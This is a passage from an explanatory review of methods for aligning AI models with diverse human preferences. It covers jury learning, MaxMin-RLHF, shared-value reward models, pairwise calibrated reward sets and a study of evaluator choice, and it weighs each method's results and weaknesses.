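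1. They train a model to predict how each evaluator would rate a new comment, using the text, the evaluator's traits and that person's past ratings.
2. The developer allots the seats on a jury, for example six women and six men, or three Black conservatives.
3. The computer draws many juries at random from the evaluators who fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
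4. The median of those averages is the verdict.

The jury seats can depend on the comment, so that women fill more of them when a comment attacks women, which gives those directly affected more say. The developer can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

The data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. For new comments, the jury model's predictions of individual ratings were wrong by 0.61 points on average. The error was 0.81 when the model used only people's group traits, and 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts one rating for everybody. The standard classifier also had larger errors for some groups than others, such as 0.83 for Asian evaluators and 1.12 for Black evaluators. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

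Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. Compared with the evaluators behind the original dataset, who were 74 per cent White, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6 per cent of comments. Evaluators had disagreed more often about the comments whose verdict changed (46.4 per cent of the time) than about the rest (37.2 per cent).

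The choice of jurors may not account for all of that 13.6 per cent. The jury model also predicted ratings better than the standard classifier when the jurors were the people who had rated the comment, so some verdicts would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the original dataset. The researchers did not report a comparison with such a jury, which would have isolated the effect of choosing different jurors.

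The main advantage is openness, because the developer has to write down how much influence each group gets. Every classifier gives some people more influence than others, usually without stating it. Gordon and colleagues want developers to publish these shares and let the people affected object, as lawyers can when the other side removes a juror. Openness doesn't make the choice a good one, though. They acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a company might use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

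The model learns to imitate each evaluator, so a careless evaluator becomes a careless juror. Taking the median of many juries limits the damage from a few such people in a large group. In a small group, the same few people fill the reserved seats repeatedly, so the median offers little protection. The system does not fill seats from a group with too few members, but it relies on people's own reports of which groups they belong to.

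### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately a single reward model predicts a minority's choices as the minority gets smaller. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of evaluators with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the minority's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the majority was ten times larger than the minority, accuracy fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than chance.

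Their remedy trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to maximise

(lowest average reward of any group) − *β* × (distance from the original model)

where *β* sets how strongly training discourages large changes. At each step, the computer finds the group that currently gets the lowest reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

Suppose one version of a chatbot gives the majority an average reward of 8 and the minority 3, while another gives the majority 6 and the minority 5. If 90 per cent of people are in the majority, the first version has the higher overall average, 7.5 against 5.9. The MaxMin rule selects the second version whatever the groups' sizes, because it compares only the rewards of the worst-off groups, 5 against 3.

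The developer can group evaluators without asking about their traits. A loop like Dawid and Skene's assigns each evaluator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the simulation, this put everyone in the right group after four rounds.

On the same pair of groups, the MaxMin model's answers beat the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time by the majority's standard and 60 per cent by the minority's. A model trained with a single reward model on a ten-to-one split won 55 and 45 per cent of the time. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the MaxMin model on groups of equal size. If so, it is fairer to compare it with a model trained with a single reward model on an even split, which won 56 and 52 per cent of the time. The minority's gain is then 8 points instead of 15. The test used only 50 prompts.

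### When the worst-off group is also small

Training for the worst-off group works only if the developer knows what that group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (AAAI 2026), Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz repeated one of the MaxMin experiments with minorities of different sizes. A language model wrote film reviews for a majority that liked positive ones and a minority that liked short ones. The minority had to make up roughly 20 per cent of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

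A small group's reward model is less accurate because it is trained on less data. Its error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If 1 per cent of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, its reward model is trained on 100 comparisons, and its error is about ten times what all 10,000 would give.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use everyone's answers to find a set of shared values, such as brevity or correctness, and use each group's answers only to estimate how much that group cares about each value. A small group then has to supply far less information.

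They tested this on film reviews and school maths problems. For the maths problems, the majority wanted short, correct answers, and the minority wanted correct answers that included guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: shared values | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
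| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Learning shared values helped most when the minority was very small, but on the maths problems it did worse than MaxMin once the minority reached 15 per cent. The tests suited the method because the researchers designed the two groups in each pair to share a value. A minority that cares about something the majority ignores might gain less, since nearly all the data behind the shared values would come from the majority. The 20 per cent threshold comes from one simulated task, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a general rule.

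Careless evaluators are a serious problem for both methods. A few of them in a small group can distort its reward model, or its estimated priorities, because the group has so few other members. If the developer groups people by their answers, careless evaluators may form their own group. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible responses. Random clicking would produce a similarly even spread, so the algorithm could misidentify careless evaluators as the worst-off group and train the model to please them.

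### Several reward models instead of one

Both methods still produce a single model that has to compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the disagreement by training several reward models, each with its own share of the vote. If 70 per cent of evaluators prefer response A to response B, reward models with 70 per cent of the vote should prefer A too. The set is pairwise calibrated to within *ε* if

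average of (share of reward models preferring A − share of evaluators preferring A)² ≤ *ε*

over all pairs of responses. The developer needs only the split on each pair, not the evaluators' identities or groups. The first reward model learns to match the splits, and each later one learns to correct the error that remains.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/*ε*. On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single model that always picks a side could. That is a weak baseline, because such a model will always miss a 70–30 split by 30 points. They did not compare against a single model that predicts percentages, which might have done much better.

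A developer could use the set to train several chatbots, then show users a range of answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random in proportion to its share. But the set reflects the pool of evaluators rather than the population, so with 90 majority and 10 minority evaluators, the minority's view would get about 10 per cent of the vote unless the developer applied representation weights first.

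Random clickers make the splits look more even than they are. If honest evaluators divide 90–10 and a fifth of the pool clicks at random, the developer sees 82–18 and trains the reward models to reproduce that split. The method keeps no record of who gave which answer, so nobody can trace the error to the random clickers.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward models whose judgments differ sharply from most people's without losing much calibration. This may remove some nonsense, but it can just as easily remove a small group with very unusual values, because leaving that group out barely changes an average over everyone.

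### Who gives feedback and how developers use it

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared the effect of choosing different evaluators with the effect of technical choices. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the data and had GPT-4o-mini score the results from 0 to 1.

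Researchers trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups to test the effect of the evaluators. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White people's ratings scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than those trained on Black people's.

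The way the researchers handled disagreement mattered more.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting did. A five-point scale reduced it by 22 per cent more than a yes-or-no scale did. In training for both emotional awareness and low toxicity, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

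Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer, but their results support a narrower claim. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every one, even though it merges a minority's view with everyone else's into a single number. The benefit may therefore come from recording how strongly people object, which a majority vote discards, rather than from preserving dissent. The researchers also changed one factor at a time, so they can't tell whether majority voting harms some groups more than others.

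It is also a weakness that GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to every model. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, which suggests that the groups judge emotional awareness differently. The models trained on Black participants' ratings may score lower only because GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to White participants', even though its scores matched human experts' 85 per cent of the time. The study did not ask members of each group which model worked better for them.

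Raters within each group also often disagreed about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learned from ratings that often conflicted.

The researchers used attention checks to catch careless participants. When they used every rating, anyone who passed the checks kept full influence, and five responses per person are too few to show how reliable that person is. Averaging reduces the effect of a careless rating, but with about three raters per response, one careless person still contributes about a third of the average.
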